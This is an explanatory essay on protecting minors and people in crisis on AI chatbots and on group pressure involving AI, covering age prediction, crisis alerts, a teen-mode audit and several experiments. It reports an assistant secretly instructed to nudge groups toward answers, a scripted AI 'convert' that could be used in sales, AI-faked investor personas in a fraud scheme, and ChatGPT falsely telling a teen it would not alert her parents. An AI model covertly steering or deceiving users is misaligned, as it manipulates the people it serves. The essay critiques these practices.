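Some protections, such as warning banners, apply to everyone, but others suit only some users. A 13-year-old should not get a chatbot that plays her boyfriend, and a man who is thinking about suicide needs a helpline number more than a well-organised answer. A product has to recognise these users before it can treat them differently, and it can usually rely only on their account records and messages.

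### Estimating age from behaviour

Age prediction uses account data and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling it out on ordinary ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. None of these signals proves much alone. An account that is inactive during school hours and used in the evening for questions about quadratic equations could belong to a pupil or a teacher. The estimate can change as evidence builds up, so an account may move into teen mode after months of being treated as an adult's.

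The owner of such an account receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. If she is an adult, she can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identity, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops trying to predict her age.

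OpenAI says its system defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age. Suppose the model gives each account a probability of belonging to a minor. A company that protects only accounts above 80% will inconvenience few adults but miss many teenagers. A 20% cut-off will catch far more teenagers, along with many adults who use the product at similar hours. Defaulting to safety means choosing a low cut-off and accepting that more adults will be treated as minors.

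If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, it may show them advertisements and the romantic roleplay or graphic violence that teen mode would restrict. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some content, and has to show their face or passport to a company they may never have heard of to get it back. Both errors have happened. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who felt that appealing invaded their privacy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. That rate would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week.

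The share of adults the system misjudges is harder to find. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and the system catches 88 of them. If it also flagged 5% of the 900 adults, 45 adults would be in teen mode, about a third of everyone there. Those adults would have a reason to appeal, but the 12 missed minors would not, and they may not know the system made a mistake. Appeals therefore correct only the errors made about adults.

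### What a chatbot can tell from the conversation

Children often reveal their age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, notice when a user is under 13 and act on it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated experiments, sending messages in the style of a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, including spelling mistakes. Some messages stated an age or school grade, while others only hinted at one, through a sum or a favourite cartoon. The researchers then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age.

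When users explicitly stated their age, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93 to 99% of the time. With hints alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as a conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked users they had identified as children, although their makers' policies generally exclude under-13s. Some insisted that the user was not a child while replying with emojis and children's slang.

The researchers wrote the messages themselves because they knew of no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots. Real children may be harder to recognise. Still, the gap between 42% and 99% suggests that what a child says outright is far better evidence than her taste in television. The failure to act has little to do with the model's ability. The model recognises the child in its reply, but other software restricts the account and may never receive that information. Companies also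 have a motive not to connect the two, since a general-audience service's duties under US children's privacy law begin when it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

### Asking, checking, or removing the feature

The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask. Self-declaration collects little data and works for honest users, but a 12-year-old can get past it by entering an earlier birth year. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined four companion apps, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Between July and September 2025, all four relied on self-declaration, app-store age ratings or both, and the regulator considered none of this robust.

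Document checks are much harder to fool, but they require all adults to identify themselves before they can talk to a chatbot about their marriage or their drinking. They may also shut out people without a passport or driving licence. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes a possible compromise in which people prove their age once on their own device, which then sends each service only a flag such as "over 18". OpenAI compromises by predicting everyone's age and asking for a face scan or document mainly from adults who dispute the result.

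Character.AI went further and removed the feature it considered risky, open-ended chat with its characters, for users under 18. It announced on 29 October 2025 that the change would take effect by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day, and the cap was due to shrink over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* describes a similar cut-off at Meta, which also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's system flags as minors.

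Removing conversations has an advantage over filtering them, because the company doesn't need a working filter for each version of the conversation. Character.AI's earlier limits on sexual content for teenagers, for example, had appeared to be missing in voice mode. But removal gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age, so its success depends on the age check. Character.AI announced an age check alongside the ban, and eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes it as a mix of the company's own and outside tools. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026.

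Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a good first step. She objected that Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages, protect privacy, or help teenagers who suddenly lost a character they depended on. The ban also left adults with the same features that had made these teenagers dependent. Her point about sudden loss is a reason to reduce access gradually, as the company did to some extent, and to tell teenagers where else to find support before their last conversation ends.

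### From a message to an alert

Age changes slowly, so a product can take days to estimate it. A crisis may leave it minutes.

Suppose a 16-year-old, whose ChatGPT account is linked to her mother's, writes that she can't see a reason to go on. A classifier checks the message, ideally together with the earlier conversation, because the same words could express despair or exaggerated frustration over a bad chemistry mark. If it detects signs of a crisis, the product can change the reply. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI says such models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

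The reply should then refer her to help outside the chat, such as a crisis line, a doctor or an adult she trusts. Both steps take place in the chat, and she remains free to ignore the advice.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company alerts a linked parent only after trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include advice, but none of the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is told if the teenager does. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring.

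Since May 2026, adults have been able to opt in to a version of the alerts that parents receive about teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for her to start the conversation herself. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides whether to send the contact a short message. The warning gives the user a chance to make contact on her own terms, with someone she chose. A teenager's alerts go to whichever parent or guardian is linked, even though she may be afraid of that person.

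Companion apps have often lacked even basic safeguards for users in crisis. In the period that eSafety examined, Character.AI directed users who mentioned self-harm to support, but Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not. Chub AI did not check messages for mentions of self-harm. Neither Chub AI nor Nomi employed anyone dedicated to safety or moderation, so neither would have had staff to review cases flagged by an alert system. Chai has since told eSafety that it redirects some harmful requests as they arrive, and Nomi has said that it has improved, or will improve, its detection of self-harm material.

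### Why most flags are wrong

Like the dog that barked at manipulative replies, even a good crisis detector produces mostly false positives, because it looks for something rare. Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

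1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of users in crisis and 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 in every million users are in crisis, nearly nine in ten of the people it flags are not. The 90% and the 1% are invented, but the 1,500 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% have conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the first rate still holds for the billion weekly users claimed for ChatGPT in September 2026, it amounts to 1.5 million people a week.

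OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates and warns that small changes in measurement could alter them considerably. The example shows that simply counting the detector's 11,335 flags would put the rate at 1.1%, more than seven times too high. The true share of people in crisis could also exceed 0.15%, because some never mention it to a chatbot.

If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people not in crisis, 57% of its flags would be correct, but it would probably miss more people who express themselves vaguely. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

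How many false alarms a product should tolerate depends on what a flag sets off. If the product only answers more carefully, about seven false alarms for every real case may be acceptable, since a novelist who gets a gentler reply about her character's death loses very little. The product should tolerate fewer if a flag alerts a parent, because the alert reveals that a teenager has been talking about something private, and a false alarm may teach her to keep a later crisis to herself.

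Human reviewers can reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. If they passed on 95% of the real cases in the example and only 5% of the mistaken ones, about 1,280 correct alerts and 500 wrong ones would go out, so 72% would be right. Reviewers may be less accurate than that. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, though judging replies is a different task from deciding whether a user is in danger.

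Review is also slow and expensive. Across a billion weekly users, the same detector would produce 11 million flags. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time staff. Alerts are possible only for accounts with a linked parent or trusted contact, which greatly reduces the work. But a small team trying to review flags within an hour would probably still need a stricter detector than the one that adjusts the chatbot's replies. As a result, the chatbot could give a teenager a crisis line without her mother being alerted, even when every part of the system works as designed.

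### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for users aged 13 to 17 under the name ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if they state an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version adds instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features to ChatGPT and doesn't require a separate app.

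Teen mode reduces sensitive content, encourages breaks and can use questions to guide a student through homework. Parents with a linked account can block ChatGPT at certain hours, and OpenAI said it was extending the alerts they receive to cover eating disorders. The company also promised that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, in line with the under-18 rules in its behaviour specification.

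The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer. It repeated its tests after the launch and ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work.

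The Youth AI Safety Institute, which conducted the audit, lists the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, along with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but says that it is independent. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) had also joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on children and AI. The verdict was very harsh despite these ties, which one would expect to soften it. But an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules also has an interest in finding failures, so the details of the tests matter more than the rating.

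### The alerts that didn't arrive

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played four teenagers with set histories. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent received an alert.

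OpenAI objected that the auditors may have finished "the bulk of their testing" before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the auditors that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and updated a help page to say so. The auditors found from their records that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by their interpretation.

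The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, but the published reply says only "some" and "others". If alerts go out in half of such cases, the chance of no alerts from five eligible accounts would be about 3%, which would make their absence strong evidence of a fault. With two eligible accounts, the chance would be 25%, and the evidence would be weak. The result also doesn't show whether the classifier missed the disclosures or a reviewer saw them and decided against an alert.

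Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers entered 990 prompts on a 13-year-old's account, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. Two alerts came, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, testers entered 450 prompts on another account, 251 of them warranting a resource. Two alerts came again, this time faster, both within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither was repeated as the conversations continued.

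The auditors conclude that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling conversations rather than on how serious any single conversation is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected the first time she mentions suicide. But the accounts with long histories had also been linked the longest, so OpenAI's explanation fits the results equally well. A better test would link new accounts, wait two days, give half of them a history of ordinary homework questions, and then disclose a crisis once on each account.

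Whichever explanation is right, the delay is a design problem. A mother is most likely to link the accounts on the evening she becomes worried, when the alerts may not yet work. The settings page could show when they will start working. The alerts could also include the time of the worrying conversation, which the auditors found missing, without revealing its contents. By comparison, the institute says that in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

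In another conversation, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although parental alerts were switched on. The model apparently either had no information that the product might alert them or didn't use it. A teenager might confide in ChatGPT because of that assurance and then learn from her mother that it was untrue.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

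The audit examined ChatGPT's replies more systematically. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers ran these prompts before and after the launch on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

After the launch, the share of ChatGPT replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that recommended a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share that named any resource, including general medical ones, fell from 77% to 74%, so ChatGPT missed about one warranted referral in four. The share that advised involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

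The hotline figure conceals large differences between topics:

| Topic of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop on depression is too large to be chance, but teen mode may not have caused it. The two rounds were weeks apart, and the auditors acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The new replies were also about half as long, and may have left out hotlines for that reason.

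According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that its own, larger data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings can be true, because the total could rise if more teenagers in distress used ChatGPT, even if each was less likely to see a hotline number. To settle the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish the share of conversations warranting a hotline in which ChatGPT showed one.

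ChatGPT also made unnecessary referrals. It gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists had judged that none of them warranted one. One unnecessary referral does no harm, but a teenager who gets one whenever she mentions losing her homework may stop reading them. ChatGPT was too cautious about ADHD and not cautious enough about depression, so raising or lowering its overall sensitivity would improve its responses to one and worsen its responses to the other.

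Clinicians thought the substance of many answers was sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or disordered eating, and repeatedly urged one tester to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But on the matched prompts, the average reading level of its answers rose from about eighth grade, which is right for a 13-year-old, to nearly tenth.

Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a follow-up question, often one checking whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger. Afterwards only 13% did. Questions at the end of an answer can be a way to keep people talking, so a developer might have good reason to discourage them, though OpenAI hasn't said that it did. But a rule against all such questions would also remove ones like "Are you safe right now?", which check for danger. The new replies still often ended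 with an offer to go on chatting.

Other parts of the product seemed to run as usual during these conversations. ChatGPT displayed a prompt to choose between two versions of its reply deep in a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep. It also displayed a request for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. Software that can recognise a possible crisis well enough to change its reply could also withhold these requests.

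The auditors tested only text chats in the United States, from accounts based around San Francisco. They also did not measure how often their scorers agreed. That omission matters little for scoring whether a reply names a hotline, which anyone can check, but it matters more for scoring whether the reply's tone was appropriate.

### "You don't have to stop talking to me"

To test the promise about feelings and dependence, the institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, family and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The answers after the launch were mostly equivalent to those before it, and a few were nearly word for word the same. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was probably deep blue. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it acknowledged their concern but added that she didn't have to stop. When asked whether they could talk all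 night, it agreed but noted that sleep is important.

The chatbot refused explicit romance and sexual roleplay. But when testers spoke to it as a boyfriend or girlfriend might, without announcing a roleplay, it sometimes replied as their partner. The filter seems to look for romantic words, so it may miss a relationship expressed in more ordinary language.

The auditors object to "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because these phrases imply a mind. These examples are less worrying than some of the others, since such phrases may make it easier for a frightened teenager to keep talking, and the auditors didn't measure whether they make anyone dependent. Their comparison between kinds of risk is stronger evidence. ChatGPT reliably suggested an adult to talk to when a tester described trouble with a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible trouble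 was her attachment to ChatGPT. The model can evidently make the referral, so developers could train it to do so in both cases.

Break reminders were also rare, appearing only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long single chats. Testers who spent three hours moving between shorter chats saw none, which suggests that the software tracks the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time on ChatGPT that day.

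### Thirteen years old, registered as 19

All of these protections depend on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. To test this, the institute opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about middle-school homework, summer camps, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. Some replies repeated that age, but ChatGPT never moved an account into teen mode or asked for proof of age.

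OpenAI told Fried that an age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting what a user says. New users get some extra content protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode. A seven-day test can't show that the accounts would never have been moved to teen mode, and OpenAI is right that a message mentioning the age of 13 might come from a parent or a novelist.

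The explanation is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to default to the safer experience when it has incomplete information, since its information about a week-old account is clearly incomplete. A user's repeated statement that they are 13 is also unusually good evidence of their age, because teenagers have an obvious reason to claim to be adults, while adults gain little by claiming to be in middle school. ChatGPT could turn on the teen protections after the second or third such statement, then use the slower prediction to decide whether to keep them. An adult who had been joking could reverse the change with a selfie.

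A reply that mentions a child's age may be worse for parents than one that doesn't. A father who sees ChatGPT explain something to his daughter "for a 13-year-old" would reasonably assume that the teen protections are on, but they may not be. To check, he would need to look in the account settings, which show the age group ChatGPT has put her in.

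## Pressure on individuals in groups

Most of the safeguards described so far, including teen mode and crisis alerts, protect one account at a time. In a group chat, much of the pressure on a person comes from the other members. For example, a cousin who won't agree to sell the family house is already outnumbered in the family's chat, and an AI assistant can add to the pressure or ease it.

### Why people go along

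In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of a line after hearing six others, who were secretly working for him, give the same obviously wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a later replication, reports that on average about 35% of the real participants followed the group.

Psychologists give two main explanations for such conformity. People treat agreement as evidence, since several people are usually less likely to be wrong than one, and they fear disapproval or exclusion if they disagree. The cousin might think that eight relatives can't all be wrong about house prices, or expect them to stop inviting her at Christmas. A product can help with the first problem by showing where each opinion came from. To help with the second, it needs to give her a way to disagree or leave without drawing attention to herself.

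Some groups go much further than ordinary conformity, which involves no threats. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote a standard account of them, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), after interviewing former prisoners of the Korean War and Chinese refugees who had been through political indoctrination. Three features Lifton described matter most here. The group controls what its members hear and whom they talk to. It makes them confess doubts and failings, which leaders can later use against them. It also treats outsiders as worth less, so a member who leaves may lose all her friends, and sometimes her home and income.

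These features reinforce one another. A member with no outside friends has nobody to check the group's claims with, and she loses more by leaving. Because the group has removed her acceptable alternatives, this is coercion even if nobody threatens her. Lifton's interviews explain how such pressure feels and works, but they can't show how often it succeeds. An assistant with a shared memory would suit such a group because it could keep a searchable record of everyone's confessions.

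### Five advisers, one opinion

People can now put the same question to several AI models and compare the answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how this affects their judgement. In the study, 348 Japanese-speaking adults each read 50 short profiles and predicted one of three things: whether the person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. They answered before and after reading AI advice. Most participants were randomly assigned one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time.

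With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from about 64% to 68% on dating, but did not change significantly on reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

When participants started with the right answer and most of the AIs were wrong, they kept their answer more often if one AI agreed with them. On income, they kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them and 60% of the time when one agreed. The figures rose from 42% to 75% on reoffending and from 32% to 65% on dating. A dissenting AI also made people less willing to take good advice. When they were wrong about someone's income and most of the AIs were right, they switched 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 46% of the time when one dissented.

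Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent at random. The AIs tended to agree on cases they got right, so part of the difference may come from the cases themselves. In a further test, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on them.

Unanimity was useful evidence in this experiment because the researchers had deliberately chosen varied models, whose mistakes partly cancelled out. Five copies of one chatbot with five different names would offer much less. Suppose the cousin asks several AIs what the house is worth. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation r. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal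 gives the number of independent voices that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five voices with a correlation of 0.9 count as 5 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.1 independent ones, compared with 2.8 at a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent voices can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand voices correlated at 0.9 count as only 1.11. The 0.9 is an illustration, and the true figure will vary with the models and the question. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text.

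Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use copied AIs to create an "artificial majority". They recommend showing users the minority view as well as the consensus. A product could also disclose which answers come from the same model and present them as one opinion, though the experiment did not test this.

### An AI that lets itself be persuaded

A single extra AI can also influence people by appearing to change its mind. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people chat with an AI that argued for healthier eating. A quarter of them talked to it alone. The rest, split into three groups, were joined by a second AI, Yuu, which also played someone to be persuaded and at first raised objections. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five exchanges in two of these groups and remained unpersuaded in the other.

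People who had first got to know Yuu in a short chat shifted their attitudes 0.63 points further on a five-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. Their acceptance also jumped in the exchange in which Yuu agreed.

Compared with people who had no second AI, by the paper's figures, attitudes shifted about 0.27 points more among people with a persuaded Yuu they had already met and 0.16 points less among those with a persuaded Yuu they hadn't met, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only reliable difference was that attitudes changed 0.36 points less when Yuu remained unpersuaded. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a doubter reduces persuasion (here, acceptance of sensible advice) than that a staged convert increases it.

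Sasaki and Inaba suggest using such agents in health programmes, online learning and marketing. In marketing, the method is hard to distinguish from trickery. A companion app could introduce a second character who worries about the price of the premium plan, asks the same questions as the user and then happily subscribes. The user would take this as the judgement of someone in her position, although the company had decided the outcome in advance. A company can avoid the problem by keeping scripted peers out of sales conversations. Disclosing that both characters work for the seller would help less, given how little "Sponsored" labels changed which book people chose.

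### A seat at the table

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI's place on the screen affects a group. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held three video discussions with a talking assistant called Lisa, on subjects such as the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers had secretly instructed Lisa to nudge each pair towards a particular answer.

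In one layout, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during any lull. In another, it appeared smaller, at the edge of the screen, and could only raise a hand until someone invited it in. In the last, it stayed out of the discussion, and each person could visit it alone in a private room.

At the table, people treated Lisa much like a colleague. They invited it to speak when the conversation slowed and contradicted it more politely than they would have in private. One participant explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans." This politeness gave Lisa more chances to push its answer. But sitting together also let the pair question Lisa jointly, and when it sided with the more opinionated partner, that person often gave the other's view more consideration.

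Pairs could send Lisa back to the edge with one click, but most kept it at the table once they had invited it. Removing it could start an argument ("Why'd you kick her out?"), and people gave way to avoid one. The cousin would have the same difficulty if she were the only one who wanted the assistant gone. Johnson and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having the AI withdraw automatically when people stop engaging with it, so that nobody has to ask.

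The private rooms let people filter what they brought back to the discussion, but also hid Lisa's influence. When one participant asked whether cooking together could create a sense of kinship, Lisa praised the idea and worked in its own theme of global connections by suggesting that students trace where each spice came from. Some participants used their rooms to prepare arguments against their partners, and one asked Lisa for "the best argument that'll just destroy their reasoning".

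Participants rated Lisa's influence on the final decision similarly across all three layouts. The layouts differed in both Lisa's visibility and users' control over it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also had no version with a neutral Lisa, so it can't show how much the hidden instruction influenced participants.

### One junior against three seniors

The pairs in that study were roughly equals. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created a situation closer to the cousin's in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors had reasons to prefer a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior had reasons to prefer a bold one. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

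Every group held one text discussion without AI and another with one of two kinds of AI support. In the first, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, phrased as gentle questions. The second added a private channel through which the junior could send objections to the AI. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, and the seniors did not know that the channel existed. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe.

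| Juniors' average rating (1–7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Interviews suggest why the private channel backfired. All messages from the AI were labeled, and some seniors dismissed them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior could then watch the group ignore her own argument without being able to defend it as hers. She also had to follow two conversations at once and sometimes wait for the AI's next turn before her point appeared. Juniors with the channel typed more, averaging about 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors tried each kind of support, so the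 effect sizes are uncertain.

The counterarguments alone worked better, but mostly by improving how juniors felt. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time, and juniors who had the counterarguments did not report reliably more influence than they had without AI. A company that judged the feature by user satisfaction would call it a success. Similarly, the cousin might feel better after an assistant raised a few doubts about the sale, but her relatives could still sell the house.

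Lee and colleagues propose requiring every member to answer a counterargument before the group can close a decision. That would make the AI's objections harder to ignore, but it is untested, and three senior members could each meet the requirement with a token reply such as "noted". They also suggest that people who use a relay should be able to approve the wording and choose when the message is sent.

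### Ninety members and no doubters

Participants in all four experiments knew which advisers were AIs, but fraudsters have no reason to tell their targets that they are using AI. In October 2025, the security company Check Point found a scam that drew people into WhatsApp groups where almost all the other members appeared to be invented. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* (2026), dates the case to 9 January 2026.

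The scam began with a text message that impersonated a financial firm, promised returns of more than 70% and linked to a group of about 90 members. Two "experts" with AI-generated profile pictures ran the group. Members asked convenient questions, celebrated their profits and never expressed doubt. Some wrote to the victim privately to reassure her. After several weeks, the experts offered access to an exclusive trading app. The app prompted users for an identity document and a deposit, then displayed invented profits.

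The groups exploited both of Asch's pressures. Ninety satisfied investors looked like strong evidence, and by the time anyone asked for money, leaving felt like "walking away from people who have already invested time and care", in Check Point's words. If one operator controlled all 90, their correlation was close to 1, so they amounted to a single source, and because that source was lying, their agreement was not evidence.

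Check Point inferred the use of AI from signs such as fluent Hebrew, the similar structure and timing of messages, and the high volume of activity. The company sells protection against such scams, so it has some interest in making them sound advanced. The phone numbers were unreachable internet numbers, and the group once reported a trade at a price the stock had never reached that day, which is strong evidence of fraud whether or not AI wrote the messages.

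Fraudsters can also stage agreement without AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* describes a case against several supposed investment clubs. The SEC alleges that each club had a "professor" and an "assistant", and that members posted screenshots of successful trades. AI mainly reduces the labour, because a fraudster no longer needs dozens of employees who can stay in character for weeks in the victim's language.

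Three kinds of company could interrupt such a scheme, and each has different information. An AI provider can see if one account keeps generating messages from grateful investors with different names. It can refuse the requests and close the account, but it would have to look at the messages together, because "Up 12% this week, thank you!" is harmless by itself. It can do nothing if the fraudster runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

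WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from reading messages, but a messaging company still knows which accounts are new and which groups they join. Before someone accepts an invitation, the app could show her that none of the group's 90 members is in her contacts and that most of them registered last month. This is untested and would produce false positives, since a new support group for people with a rare illness might look much the same. A warning would therefore be more suitable than a block.

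App stores had a clearer opportunity to stop the fraud. The app contained no trading software and only displayed pages from the fraudsters' server, so a scan for malicious code would have found little. Google had removed it by the time of Check Point's report, but Apple still offered it. Before listing an app that takes deposits, a store could ask for the developer's financial licence and confirm it with the regulator. Until stores do this reliably, the SEC's advice that an app isn't legitimate just because a well-known store lists it is sensible.

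### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI offered group chats in ChatGPT for about eight months. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the feature began as a trial in four places in November 2025 and expanded worldwide soon afterwards. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply, and any member could prompt a reply by mentioning it by name. OpenAI suggested using the feature to plan trips, choose restaurants or settle a friendly debate with "an impartial referee".

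Several of its rules protected individuals. People joined only by accepting an invitation, and they could see who was in the chat and leave at any time. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in the group or form new memories from it. If the cousin had told ChatGPT privately that she was short of money, it could not have used this when her relatives asked how to change her mind. ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for the whole group when someone under 18 took part, and parents could switch group chats off.

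The rules gave a minority less protection against a majority. Any member could share the invitation link, so someone who had agreed to chat with two relatives might end up in a group with ten. Members could also remove anyone except the group's creator. This helps a friendly group remove a disruptive member, but eight relatives could also use it to expel the one who disagrees. To address these problems, the product could require existing members to approve each newcomer and delay removals while a decision is open. Neither suggestion has been tested.

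Group chats also accepted custom instructions for how ChatGPT should respond. If the cousin's uncle wrote, "Be practical and help us get this sale done," ChatGPT would no longer be impartial, though she might still think it was. A label on an AI participant should therefore show that it is an AI, who gave it instructions, and what those instructions were. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, seniors discounted messages they knew came from an AI. That hurt the junior whose words the AI was relaying, but it could help the cousin when the AI is speaking for the majority. None of the four experiments tested labels that disclose the instructions.

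The assistant's summaries can also present a disagreement as a consensus, as in "The family wants to sell." It would be more accurate to say "Six want to sell, one doesn't and two haven't answered", but everyone would know who disagreed. An assistant could collect votes privately and show the totals only after everyone has answered. This would stop people from copying the first few answers, although it could not hide a lone dissenter whose views the family already knows.

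A private channel between each member and the assistant would let the cousin ask what the contract means or how to say that she needs more time. The assistant would post on her behalf only with her approval. This channel differs from the relay that backfired, but no experiment described here tested one with someone under pressure. Johnson and colleagues' private rooms suggest two precautions. The assistant should have no hidden goal, and if the uncle uses his own channel to ask for help wearing her down, it should decline but still help him explain why he wants to sell.

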